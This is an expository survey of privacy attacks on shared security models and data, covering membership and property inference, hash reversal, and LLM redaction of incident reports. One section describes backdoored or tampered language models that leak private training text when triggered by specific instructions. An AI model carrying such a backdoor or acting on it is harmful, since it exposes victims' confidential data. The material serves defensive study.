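Random guessing is correct half the time. An outsider would probably not have access to more examples from the same source, but a fellow member of a sharing community realistically could, because members face the same attackers and receive one another's samples.

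The simplest attack uses the model's loss on an example. If the model gives the correct label a confidence of $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.02 at 98% confidence and 0.51 at 60%. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the attacker guesses that an example was in the training data if its loss is below some cut-off.

Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a network they had trained on 25,000 small photographs. The network labelled 92% of new photographs correctly, and the attack correctly guessed whether a photograph had been in the training set 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which should be the easiest to identify as training data, the attack was right only 48% of the time. None of the 1% with the highest loss had been in the training set, so the attack could reliably confirm only that a photograph was absent.

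High confidence doesn't prove that a model trained on an example, because some examples are easy to classify. A network will label a clear photograph of a ship with near-certainty whether or not the photograph was in its training set, and a detector will do the same with a close copy of well-known malware. The attacker therefore needs to know what confidence to expect with and without the example in the training set.

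Shadow models provide this comparison. The attacker trains them to imitate the target, using their own data, and so knows which records went into each one. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the technique in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained another model to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on records in their training sets from their outputs on other records, then applied it to the target's outputs.

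"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tests an attack that guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attack was run on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, without knowledge of which algorithm either service used. Its median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's. The attack relies on shadow models, which are trained to imitate the target, and it still reached 90% against Google's models when the shadow models were trained only on artificial records. The target models sorted records into more than two categories and returned a confidence for each. A detector with two labels reveals less per answer, so the figures probably overstate the risk for malware detection.

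Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack makes the comparison separately for each example. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the file in question and some without it, and records each one's confidence $p$ in the correct label. Because confidences cluster near 1, the attacker spreads them out with the logit transformation, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each group's results then roughly follow a bell curve, defined by their average and standard deviation. The attacker queries the target model with the file and calculates which of the two curves makes the target's transformed confidence more likely.

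Suppose the scaled confidence for a file averages 4 when the file was in the training data and 2 when it was not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. These averages correspond to confidences of about 98% and 88%. If the target's scaled answer is 4, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(4-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(4-2)^2/2}} = e^2 \approx 7.4.$$

The answer is 7.4 times as likely if the file was in the training data as if it was not. The attacker's conclusion should also depend on how likely the file was to be there before they saw the answer. If they put that chance at 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 7.4:99, or a probability of about 7%. An intruder would probably not give up a working server on that evidence. A scaled answer of 6 would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 403, and would raise the same 1% chance to 80%.

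The same two curves show why average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. Say they hold for every file, and the attacker tests 10,000 files, of which 100 were in the training data. The attacker has to choose how high a scaled confidence must be to count as a hit:

| Cut-off | Members found (of 100) | False hits (of 9,900) | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |
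| 4 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 5.09 | 14 | 10 | 58% |

With a cut-off of 3, the attack wins the coin-toss game 84% of the time, but 95% of the records it flags as members are not members. Raising the cut-off to 5.09 limits false positives to 0.1% of non-members. The attack then finds few members, but an attacker could begin to act on the results.

Carlini and colleagues therefore judge an attack by its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By this measure, the loss attack found no members, while the likelihood-ratio attack did about ten times as well as earlier ones. They also compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and the other is right about each person with 50.05% probability. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone.

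The likelihood-ratio attack takes a lot of computation because it requires training shadow models. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that one strong attack uses 256 of them. The paper reduces the computation by training many shadow models at once as different paths through one large network, with comparable attack performance. Attacks are also still improving. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports two that outperform all the leading attacks it tested.

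### When many files look the same to the model

In the game, a file either was in the training data or was not. This distinction is less clear for malware, because attackers release many variants of the same program and a detector often works with a numerical summary of the file. If two files have the same summary, the model gives them the same score, and an attacker who relies on the model's outputs cannot tell which was in the training data.

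*The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2024) measured how often test apps look the same, or nearly the same, to a malware detector as apps in its training data. The detectors describe each app by a list of ones and zeros, for features such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses it contains. In one collection, roughly 10% to 40% of the test apps in a given month had exactly the same list as some training app, and in another, 10% to 30% did. In the team's own data from Google Play, apps with identical or nearly identical lists often made up more than half of the test set. All of these were distinct apps, and the test apps were newer than the training apps.

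The detectors did much better on apps that matched training data. In one test, the best detector missed 30% of malicious apps overall, but 56% once Liu and colleagues removed those apps. Membership inference exploits this kind of difference, but here it would also pick out apps that nobody had submitted.

This gives victims some anonymity. If a thousand companies receive variants of the same ransomware and all the variants have the same summary, a hit shows only that somebody submitted one of them. It does little to keep an investigation secret, though, because the ransomware's author mainly wants to know whether defenders have caught any variant. If the PDF written for a single company has an unusual summary, neither the company's anonymity nor the investigation's secrecy is protected.

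Near-duplicates also make attacks hard to score. If a test treats a variant of a training record as a non-member, it counts flagging that variant as a member as an error, even when the attacker would consider it a success.

### Whether it works on a good detector

There is a serious case that membership inference poses little threat to a detector that performs as well on new files as on old ones. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, compared existing attacks with a baseline that needs no scores and no shadow models. It says "in" if the model labels the record correctly and "out" if it does not. If the model is right on a share $a_R$ of its training records and a share $a_E$ of new ones, the baseline wins the game with probability

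$$\frac{a_R + (1-a_E)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_R-a_E}{2}.$$

The difference $a_R - a_E$ is the generalisation gap. Li and colleagues tested models for images, shopping records and hospital stays. On every data set except one of handwritten digits, the best attack's advantage over guessing was less than 1.5 times the baseline's. On the digits, the best attack's advantage was only two percentage points.

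Such attacks have little to exploit in an accurate malware detector. One of the published models that Rigaki and Garcia copied classified 98.86% of test files correctly. Even if it classified every training file correctly, the gap between training and test accuracy would be 1.14 percentage points, and the baseline would win 50.6% of games. An attack with 1.5 times that advantage would still win less than 51%. Hiding scores cannot remove the leak entirely, because the baseline uses only labels.

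Some reported successes may also come from a flawed test. If the members are malware samples from 2024 and the non-members are from 2026, a program could separate them by the tools used to build them, without querying the model. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem in tests of detectors, where a model trained on benign apps from one app store and malware from others can learn to distinguish the stores. Malware collections grow in dated batches, so this mistake is easy to make. A fair test uses members and non-members from the same period and sources, and measures how well someone could guess membership from the files alone.

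The main weakness in the sceptical argument is that Li and colleagues measured average success and didn't use the likelihood-ratio attack. Carlini and colleagues showed that this attack worked on a network trained with standard methods to reduce overfitting. But that network still had an eight-point gap, so the result doesn't directly apply to a detector with a one-point gap.

A better reason for caution is that a small average gap can hide a few badly exposed records. Carlini and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model may have to memorise some examples to reach the best possible accuracy. It is likely to memorise the unusual ones, which in a malware collection include tools built for a single victim. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* distinguishes an attack's success across a whole data set from its success on each record, measured over many target models. A community testing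 its own detector would need to measure success on each record.

A dishonest contributor can also make the leak worse before the model is trained. In *Truth Serum* (2022), the attacker adds between 1 and 16 copies of an example to the training data, all with the wrong label. In tests on 250 randomly chosen photographs, such attacks improved membership inference by one to two orders of magnitude. The mislabelled copies push the model towards the wrong label, so one correctly labelled copy noticeably changes its output. An intruder with a member's stolen account could submit their own PDF several times as "benign", then query the trained model to find out whether the victim had submitted it as malicious. A community can reject identical files with conflicting labels, but the intruder can vary the file without changing the features that the detector uses.

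Researchers have tested membership inference much less often on security models than on models trained on photographs, shopping records or hospital data. *Privacy Benchmarking of Intrusion Detection Systems* calls existing evaluations inconsistent and often inadequate, particularly for privacy attacks, and adds tests for membership inference and model extraction to an evaluation tool. *A Membership Inference and Adversarial Attack Defense Framework for Network Traffic Classifiers* (2024) proposes a defence for intrusion detectors. *Don't Trust Us* (2026), which designs a privacy-aware pipeline for detecting Android malware, names membership inference and model inversion as risks but leaves them out of scope. Nobody seems to have measured how many members of a malware detector's training data an attack can find at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Until someone does, the risk looks small for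 widely circulated malware and unknown for files written for one target.

### Learning about the data as a whole

In property inference, the attacker tries to learn what the training data have in common, rather than anything about individual files. The attacker again trains shadow models, half on data with some property and half on data without it, then trains an attack model to predict from a model's parameters which half it belongs to. The attacker then runs the attack model on the target's parameters. An attacker with only black-box access sends every model the same queries and uses the answers in place of the parameters.

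One of the earliest demonstrations used network traffic. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) built a classifier that separates web traffic from DNS traffic, the lookups that turn domain names into addresses. They used real connection records from a network operator, leaving out the IP addresses. The attack aimed to reveal whether the web traffic in the training data had gone to Google. They trained 70 shadow classifiers, half with web traffic that went only to Google and half with none that did. The attack model recognised Google traffic with a precision of 0.95 (95% of its positive answers were correct) and a recall of 0.93 (it found 93% of the cases).

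A real attack would be harder, because a community's training data would contain some traffic from each of many networks, and the attacker would have to detect a modest difference in the mix. The classifiers were support vector machines, which store the training records closest to the decision boundary. The attack model judged these records one at a time, so the scores count records rather than classifiers.

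That storage is a more direct leak than the one Ateniese and colleagues set out to show, because anyone who receives the model file also receives some of the training records. The one-class support vector machine that Preuveneers and Joosen tested as a shareable detector is the same kind of model. If a company trained one on its own benign traffic, the file could contain descriptions of its ordinary connections. A community that wants to share model files should check them for stored training records before it considers subtler attacks.

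*Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a neural network that detects Bitcoin mining from a processor's performance counters, which record low-level hardware activity. The attack revealed whether the network's training logs came from machines with patches for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that let programs read memory they should not have access to. An attacker who learned this about a company's detector would know which exploits to try first.

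Neural networks are harder to compare than support vector machines because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering them changes the model file but not the network's outputs. Ganju's master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), compared several ways to handle this problem, and the most effective one treated each network as a group of sets. Ganju warns that anomaly detectors trained on network logs could leak information about the computer network, but the experiments used synthetic data, census records and handwritten digits.

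Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one record, but Ateniese and colleagues point out that it does not protect facts about the whole data set. In *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to defend against property inference directly. In their scenario, a bank shares a model that predicts which customers will accept a telemarketing offer, but wants to hide the percentage of its customers who have defaulted on a loan. The attacker tries to work out whether that percentage is above or below 5%.

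Their attack adapts to its target. An ordinary property inference attack treats all shadow models alike, and does badly if the target comes from a bank with different customers. Yang, Xu and colleagues give more weight to shadow models that resemble the target. If $F_i$ stands for the parameters or answers of shadow model $i$, its weight is

$$r_i = \frac{\text{density of } F_i \text{ among possible targets}}{\text{density of } F_i \text{ among shadow models}}.$$

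In this defence, the bank simulates the attacker before it releases anything. The bank adjusts its model to increase the attack's error while keeping its own predictions accurate. The simulated attacker then retrains on the adjusted model, and these steps repeat until the model stops changing or the process reaches a set limit. To save time, the bank trains only 100 shadow models and estimates another 400 by calculating how the parameters would shift if some of the data changed.

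Yang, Xu and colleagues used 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank and split them between the bank and the attacker in 100 different ways. They also tested the defence without each of its two main components:

| Defence | Attack success, white-box | Attack success, black-box | Model accuracy, white-box / black-box | Time, white-box / black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55% | 52% | 89.7% / 89.6% | 142 s / 259 s |
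| Simulated attacker does not adapt | 60% | 61% | 90.0% / 89.0% | 136 s / 232 s |
| All shadow models trained from scratch | 50% | 50% | 89.0% / 89.3% | 544 s / 650 s |

If both answers are equally common, guessing would succeed half the time, so the full method leaves the attacker with very little advantage over guessing. Existing defences did worse in the same tests. Those that add noise often made the model noticeably less accurate, and those that prepare for a fixed attacker protected less well against one that adapts. The full method also did better than existing defences for a second property (the share of customers with a housing loan) and for a logistic regression.

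The differences within the table are less certain. If each of the 100 splits supplied one target model, chance would move a success rate by about five percentage points either way, so 50%, 55% and 60% are hard to tell apart. The attacker's records also came from the same bank as the defender's, so the experiment did not really test the adaptive attack in the case that motivated it, where the attacker and defender are different banks.

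The defence also requires the owner to choose in advance which property to hide, which would be a problem for a sharing community. A bank may know that it needs to protect its default rate. But a shared intrusion detector could reveal which members contributed training data, what software they run and how quickly they install patches, and the community might not think of all of these properties before releasing the model.

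In model inversion, the attacker uses a model to fill in a missing part of an input, or to construct a typical input for one of its labels. Yang, Xu and colleagues mention a well-known case in which researchers inferred patients' genetic traits from a model's outputs and facts such as height, age and weight. Shokri and colleagues object that this is not necessarily a leak of training data. If a gene and a visible trait are correlated in the whole population, an accurate model will reveal the gene even for people whose records were not in its training data. Inversion also usually produces a composite rather than a real record.

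Inverting a malware detector's "malicious" label would produce a blend of millions of unrelated files, which is of little use. The risk is greater when a label covers a single source. An intruder could use a model of one company's normal traffic to learn what that traffic looks like and how to blend in. Attacks on the updates that members exchange while training a model together can even recover actual records.

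### Language models tuned on incident reports

A language model can leak a training record by repeating it, because it returns text rather than the label or number that a detector returns. A security team might fine-tune a language model on its own incident reports so that it can draft new ones or suggest ATT&CK codes. Those reports contain hostnames, email addresses and sometimes passwords. The same names recur across reports, which makes them easier for the model to memorise.

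*PreCurious* describes how an attacker can extract such text by having the model generate many passages, then filtering and ranking them to find those most likely to come from the training data. One useful sign is that the tuned model assigns a passage a much higher probability than another model does. Filtering and ranking the passages is a form of membership inference, and false positives matter here too, because a language model can also generate a plausible hostname that does not exist.

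*PreCurious* introduces an attack in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model and publishes it for others to download. When a team tunes this model on private text, the tuned model leaks more of that text than it would have without the tampering, including secrets word for word.

*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) shows that a team can also expose private data after tuning, when it merges models. Merging combines the parameters of two language models to get the skills of both without further training. The attacker offers a model trained to respond to certain instructions by recalling hidden text before answering. If the team merges it with a model tuned on private data, the attacker can use those instructions on the merged model to recover private text or to test whether a given sample was in the training data.

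Neither paper is about incident reports, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how much text a model tuned on such reports repeats from them. Both attacks also require the victim to use a model from an untrusted source. That is plausible in threat intelligence, because a team that wants to keep its reports off other companies' servers often downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware. The team then has to know who made the model and whether anyone has altered it.

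Security teams use generative models to create artificial network traffic, which gives them extra examples of rare attacks. *Privacy Aware Generative Augmentation* warns that these models may memorise distinctive connections from the real traffic they were trained on.

The most reliable protection is to remove names and hostnames from the reports before tuning, since a model can't memorise a name that was never in its training text. Analysts already do this before they share a report, and it is just as hard to automate here. A program can miss hostnames that expose the victim, or delete indicators the model was supposed to learn.

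## What samples, incident reports and hashed indicators give away

A detection model leaks its training data indirectly, through its scores or parameters, whereas files, network captures and incident reports often contain the victim's name, addresses and correspondence. Members can remove or disguise these details before sharing, but they can easily miss some or delete the intelligence as well.

### Files uploaded for a malware check

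Organisations sometimes share files without meaning to, as when an employee uploads a suspicious attachment to a public scanning service that lets other users see it. Preuveneers and Joosen summarise a study by Weathersby of 1,012 randomly chosen, non-malicious PDFs that people had uploaded to online scanners. Of these, 72% contained several pieces of personal information. Most held nothing more sensitive than the author's name, but a small percentage contained credit card numbers, phone numbers or IP addresses.

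A false alarm can lead users to expose many confidential files through online sandboxes. In April 2025, Microsoft's security product Defender XDR wrongly flagged links to documents in Adobe's cloud as malicious. Users of the sandbox ANY.RUN submitted over a thousand of these links to check them, and submissions from users on the free plan made the documents public. According to Pandagle (2025), this exposed more than 1,700 documents from over a hundred companies before ANY.RUN set the analyses to private. The users were roughly following security training, which recommends opening suspicious links in isolation.

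The threat intelligence firm Cyjax found similar leaks in an earlier study that covered three sandbox services over three days. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Expose Sensitive Data via Malware Analysis Sandboxes* reported that all three had public feeds from which anyone could view or download submitted files. Cyjax looked only at PDFs and emails that the services had not marked as malicious, and collected just over 200 invoices and purchase orders. One software company seemed to be submitting every purchase order it received from customers, who had not uploaded anything themselves. The documents showed which organisations used its product and whom to contact about purchases there, which would help an attacker write a convincing fake email from the supplier.

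WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, warns that malware samples contain more company-specific data than they used to, because phishing and executive fraud target particular firms. A fake invoice may name the company, its finance director and a real supplier.

WaterISAC notes that attackers have long used scanning services to check whether antivirus products detect their files. An intruder who wrote a PDF for a single company can search for the PDF's hash on a service that allows hash searches. If they find a match, they learn that somebody has found the file, which membership inference could only suggest. WaterISAC therefore encourages members to send samples from sensitive investigations to a sharing centre rather than to a scanning service.

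An analyst can't redact a sample the way they would redact a report. Changing a single byte changes the file's hash, so recipients couldn't use the new hash to find the original on their own machines. The analyst can instead share just the hash and the addresses the file contacts, but then nobody else can examine the file or train a detector on it.

### Network captures and misclassified examples

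A packet capture is a recording of network traffic, and it contains much more than the attack:

| Part of the capture | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| IP addresses | The victim's location, network layout and services |
| Hardware addresses | The manufacturers of the victim's devices |
| Domain lookups | Names of internal servers, and sites that staff visit |
| Login traffic | User names and the company's Windows domain |
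| Unencrypted content | Emails, documents and passwords |
| Timestamps | When the attack happened, which a reader can match with a reported outage |

Preuveneers and Joosen give a sample policy for software that protects such data automatically. The policy classifies the capture file as identifying and encrypts it. It classifies the destination address as something that could identify the victim when combined with other facts, and the source address as harmless. This works for an attack from outside, where the destination is the victim. But when malware inside the network contacts its operator, the source is the victim's machine and the destination is the attacker's server. The policy would then publish the victim's address and disguise the attacker's, which other members need to block.

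Some of these details are sensitive only temporarily. Preuveneers and Joosen suggest withholding an attacker's address during an investigation, so that the attacker doesn't notice it, and releasing the address once countermeasures are in place.

Sharing misclassified examples is harder to delay, because members need them to fix the detector. An example that raised a false alarm comes from the organisation's normal business, such as an invoice or a connection to a supplier. The Adobe documents were false alarms of this kind.

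If the detector missed an attack, the example shows how to get past it. The small denial-of-service tree misses attacks with replies longer than 935 bytes, and an attacker with query access would need about sixteen queries to find that threshold. Someone who sees one missed attack with a 1,000-byte reply knows a length that works without making any queries. A missed malware variant is most revealing alongside a version that the detector caught, because comparing the two byte by byte shows which changes might have made the difference.

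A member could share only the numbers that the detector computes from a file or connection. This would hide the text of an invoice, but the numbers for the denial-of-service tree include the length of the reply, so they would still show how to evade detection. Waiting to share until a corrected model is ready would keep this information from attackers, but would leave the other members exposed for longer.

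### Redacting incident reports with language models

Vasan and colleagues tested whether language models can remove a victim's identity from an incident report. They started with five accounts of real intrusions from The DFIR Report, a website that publishes detailed incident analyses. The accounts average about 5,400 words. Their writers had already removed the victims' identities, so the team added a new identity to each account.

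The planted values included names, email addresses, employee numbers and internal network addresses. They also included machine names, Windows domains and service accounts derived from the names. The team put each value where that type of value would normally appear, such as an email address in the output of a password-stealing tool. They also added phrases about the organisation's industry, size and region. No single phrase identifies the victim, but together the phrases may leave only a few candidates.

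The team tuned its prompts on one report and tested the models on the other four, which contained 92 distinct planted values and 10 descriptive phrases. Each model had to list what to remove and suggest replacements. It processed each report three times, and an item counted only if it appeared in at least two runs. One prompt prioritised privacy, so that no reader could work out which organisation had been attacked, while the other prioritised utility, to keep the intelligence intact.

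| Model | Priority | Planted values missed (of 92) | Other values removed | Phrases removed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Privacy | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Privacy | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | Privacy | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Utility | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Utility | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | Utility | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Vasan and colleagues conclude that the models remove too much when the prompt puts privacy first and leak information when it puts utility first. Under the utility prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 missed far more planted values than under the privacy prompt, and all three models left in at least half of the descriptive phrases.

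The evidence for excessive removal comes mostly from GPT-5.5, which deleted 50 values that identified nobody, or 35% of everything it removed. Claude Opus 4.8 made only one such deletion under the privacy prompt and 12 under the utility prompt, the reverse of what one would expect. GLM 5.2 made about the same number under both prompts. Each deletion also counts equally, although losing the attacker's server address does much more damage than losing a stock phrase.

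Even a low miss rate can be too high, because one leftover hostname may identify the victim. GLM 5.2 missed about 3.3% of the planted values under the privacy prompt, and the reports contained 23 each on average. If every value carried that risk independently, the chance of a report with no misses would be

$$(1-0.033)^{23} \approx 0.46.$$

Real misses probably cluster in some reports, which would leave more reports with none. Four reports are too few to estimate the rate well. The original articles may also have been in the models' training data, which could have made the planted details easier to spot.

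### Why an address is easier to find than to assign

A simple program can find every IP address in a report, but deciding which ones to remove is harder because the attacker's addresses look the same as the victim's. Hostnames present the same problem. An intruder who logs in remotely may leave the name of their own computer in the victim's logs, alongside the names of the victim's servers. The intruder's computer name is a useful indicator, but a tool that removes all machine names deletes it too. Existing redaction tools recognise types of value but don't determine whose they are, so Vasan and colleagues had no tool to compare the models with. Other privacy tools for threat intelligence avoid the problem by working on structured STIX fields, where the format indicates which values are sensitive.

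Some details both identify the victim and help explain the attack. Under the utility prompt, all three models left in the same three internal addresses. An internal address identifies part of the victim's network, but it may also show the intruder's route from one machine to the next, which may be the most useful part of the report. Somebody has to decide how much risk of identification the route is worth, and a better model would not settle that. Vasan and colleagues therefore call for explicit redaction policies. In the meantime, consistent replacements can help. If an analyst writes "server A" wherever the same address occurs, readers can still follow the route.

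Vasan and colleagues consider a self-hosted model closer to a requirement than a preference for this task, because a model hosted by another company would receive the unredacted report. GLM 5.2, whose weights are public, makes self-hosting practical. Its overall redaction scores were similar to those of the other two models, though it left three descriptive phrases in place even when privacy was the priority. At list prices, running the study's four experiments cost about $75 with GLM 5.2, $84 with GPT-5.5 and $207 with Claude Opus 4.8. These figures don't include the hardware an organisation would need to run the model itself.

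Combining the models' results would have caught every planted value, since at least one model flagged each value under the privacy prompt. But an organisation that wants to keep its reports in-house could combine only models it can host, and the combined list would also include each model's unnecessary deletions.

### Reversing a hashed address

A member can share the hash of an address instead of removing the address. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a fixed-length string, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate the input from the output. Another member can hash the addresses in their own logs and check whether any match the shared hash. The original address seems to stay hidden from everyone else.

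The weakness is that there are so few possible addresses. An IPv4 address, the older and still common kind, has 32 bits, so there are $2^{32}$ of them, or about 4.3 billion. An attacker can reverse a hash with a dictionary attack:

1. List every address from 0.0.0.0 to 255.255.255.255.
2. Hash each one.
3. Compare the results with the shared hash.
4. Read off the address that produced the match.

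At ten million hashes a second, trying every IPv4 address takes at most about seven minutes. The attacker can also store the results and look up later hashes almost instantly. With 32 bytes for each hash and 4 for each address, the table needs about 155 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive.

A salt is a random value that the sender adds to the address before hashing. It makes the stored table useless, because the attacker would need a new table for every salt. But recipients need the salt to hash their own addresses for comparison, and anyone who has it can repeat the seven-minute search. If every indicator has its own salt, honest members must hash their entire logs again for each indicator. MISP also can no longer link two events that contain the same address, because the hashes differ.

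A slow hash such as PBKDF2 repeats the calculation many times. If each repetition takes as long as one ordinary hash, the times at ten million hashes a second are as follows:

| Method | Trying every possibility | Checking one million logged addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SHA-256 | 7 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| SHA-256 with a known salt | 7 minutes per salt | 0.1 seconds per salt |
| PBKDF2, 1,000 repetitions | 5 days per salt | 100 seconds per salt |
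| PBKDF2, 1,000,000 repetitions | 14 years per salt | 28 hours per salt |
| Address and port together, plain SHA-256 | 326 days | 0.1 seconds |

Slowing the hash slows both sides equally. If there are $N$ possible addresses, a member checks $n$ of them, and each takes time $c$, then

$$\frac{\text{attacker's time}}{\text{member's time}} = \frac{N \times c}{n \times c} = \frac{N}{n}.$$

A slower hash slows members and attackers by the same factor, so an attacker still has about 4,300 times as much work as a member with a million addresses to check. An attacker with a hundred machines would need little more than an hour for the version with 1,000 repetitions.

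An attacker who wants to know whether a particular company is the victim only has to try that company's addresses. Even a block of 65,536 addresses takes less than seven seconds with 1,000 repetitions, which is less work than the honest member with a million addresses has to do.

Preuveneers and Joosen suggest hashing an address together with its network port, which raises the number of combinations to $2^{48}$, or about 281 trillion. A complete table of hashes would then be too large for most attackers to store. But much internet traffic uses a few standard ports, and an attacker could search all addresses with the 20 most likely ports in less than two and a half hours. The method also misses matches when two members saw the same server on different ports.

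A keyed hash, such as HMAC, uses a secret key instead of a public salt. This protects the addresses from outsiders and from a platform operator who doesn't have the key. But every member who compares addresses needs the key, so a dishonest member or someone who steals a member's account could still run the dictionary attack. Private comparison protocols avoid giving anyone a hash they can test offline without limit.

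Hashing protects other indicators to the extent that they are hard to guess. There are too many IPv6 addresses to try one by one, though an attacker can still test a suspected company's known addresses. Email addresses often follow a pattern, so an attacker with a staff list can work out the likely addresses and hash them all. A file's hash is safe from anyone who couldn't guess the file's contents, but the malware's author has the file and can recognize its hash.

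A weak hash can also undo stronger protection. Preuveneers and Joosen warn that encrypting a value is pointless if the same record contains an unsalted hash of it and few values are possible. Yet their sample policy stores a destination address in three forms: encrypted, hashed with PBKDF2, and hashed with plain SHA-256. Anyone who receives the record can recover the address in minutes by reversing the plain hash. The policy is an illustration, but an administrator who copied it would expose every IPv4 address it was supposed to protect.

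### Making the details less precise

Another option is to shorten the address, for example from 1.2.3.4 to 1.2, a prefix it shares with 65,535 other addresses. This is one way to achieve k-anonymity, which requires each record to look the same as at least $k-1$ others on the identifying fields. Those records can all belong to the same organisation, so if one university owns every address that begins with 1.2, the shortened address still identifies the university. Shortening an attacker's address removes most of its value, because blocking the whole range would cut off thousands of unrelated machines.

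Preuveneers and Joosen point out that such methods are also designed for complete data sets, while communities share events one at a time. When a member reports a new attack, there may be no similar record for it to blend in with, and waiting for one would delay the warning.

### The case for open sharing

In *Sharing Is Caring*, Jesus, Bains and Chang argue that organisations exaggerate the confidentiality problem and that simple sanitisation or a better-designed platform could make open sharing safe. They examined more than 500 fields in six sharing formats and judged whether each could contain confidential information. In every format except VERIS, which documents incidents in detail, at most about 20% of the fields were risky.

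They also studied 1,048,570 items published in open feeds between October 2014 and June 2022. Three people classified the information, with help from automatic searches for email addresses, first names and countries. They found potentially confidential information in only 0.1% of items, even though they counted doubtful cases as confidential. About 91% of the information was simple indicators, such as malicious addresses and file hashes.

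Jesus and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only open, free feeds, and that people may share only what already seems safe. This is a serious limitation, because the 0.1% figure leaves out the data that organisations hold back, which is what the confidentiality objection is about.

The percentage also depends on what counts as an item. Jesus and colleagues call the items events, but they are probably single attributes. When Preuveneers and Joosen counted one of the same feeds in 2023, it had only 1,485 events, containing 487,751 attributes, or about 328 per event on average. If each attribute had an independent 0.1% chance of being confidential, 28% of events of that size would contain at least one confidential attribute. The true share is probably lower because confidential details tend to occur together, but it could still be far above 0.1%.

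Jesus and colleagues propose, but have not built, a platform that would let organisations publish under lasting pseudonyms after removing confidential details. It would also give them plausible deniability, so that nobody could use a report as evidence against them, and a private channel for others to warn them about a leak. A lasting pseudonym lets contributors earn a reputation, but it also links all their reports, so anyone who recognises the victim in one report can identify the source of the rest. Jesus and colleagues accept that many reports from one source can reveal its technology and staff. They expect this to become a substantial threat only when sharing is fast and plentiful, which is the kind of sharing they want to encourage.

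Their argument is convincing for the address of a server that attacks thousands of companies, but weaker for a file written for one victim. They consider a shared malware hash harmless because it reveals little more than that somebody saw the malware, but that is what the intruder wants to know. Relying on simple sanitisation also looks optimistic for written reports, given how the language models did on the planted identities.

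The sandbox leaks support the other half of the argument, about better design. Sanitisation would not have helped the users who submitted the Adobe links if they didn't realise they were publishing anything. If ANY.RUN had kept free analyses private by default, those submissions would not have made the documents public, and no cryptography would have been needed.

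## Encrypting model files so that only chosen members can open them

The owner of a detection model can't redact it like a report, because the detector can't run without the thresholds and weights that an attacker wants to read. The owner can still control who opens the file by encrypting it before it reaches MISP, so that the administrators of the receiving servers can't read the model they store.

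For a short list of recipients, ordinary public-key encryption is enough. The sender encrypts the model once, then encrypts the key separately for each recipient. This gets awkward when the sender wants to reach every analyst in the community, including those who join later. Attribute-based encryption lets the sender set a condition, and anyone whose attributes satisfy it can decrypt the model. These attributes describe a person, such as their role or employer, unlike the attributes of a MISP event, which hold indicators.

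### How the policy works as a lock

Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, gave the first construction in which the sender chooses the policy. A key issuer creates a public key for everyone and a secret master key, which it uses to make each member a private key for that member's attributes. To encrypt, a sender needs only the public key, the message and a policy. A recipient can decrypt the message only if the attributes in their key satisfy the policy, and no server has to check.

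Preuveneers and Joosen, of KU Leuven, use the example of a model that an analyst, or Charlie at Company123, may open:

$$\text{role: analyst} \;\lor\; (\text{subject: charlie} \,\land\, \text{organization: company123}).$$

To encrypt under this policy, the sender picks a random secret number $s$ and divides it among the attributes. Being an analyst is enough on its own, so that attribute gets $s$ itself. The other two must work only together, so the sender draws a random straight line $q(x) = s + ax$ and gives "charlie" the value $q(1)$ and "company123" the value $q(2)$. One point on a line says nothing about where the line starts, but two points determine it:

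$$s = 2q(1) - q(2).$$

If $s = 7$ and $a = 5$, the shares are 12 and 17, and $2 \times 12 - 17 = 7$.

The ciphertext can't contain these shares openly, so the scheme hides them as exponents. It uses a group with an element $g$, for which computing $g^a$ is easy but recovering $a$ from it is infeasible. It also uses a pairing $e$, a function satisfying $e(g^a, g^b) = e(g,g)^{ab}$. The sender hides the message by multiplying it by $e(g,g)^{\alpha s}$, where $\alpha$ is a secret from the setup.

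Each member's private key contains its own random number $r$. One part of the key lets any member compute $e(g,g)^{(\alpha+r)s}$, which is the mask on the message with a second mask on top. The parts for individual attributes yield the shares, each multiplied by $r$. A member with enough shares can combine them into $e(g,g)^{rs}$ and remove the second mask:

$$\frac{e(g,g)^{(\alpha+r)s}}{e(g,g)^{rs}} = e(g,g)^{\alpha s}.$$

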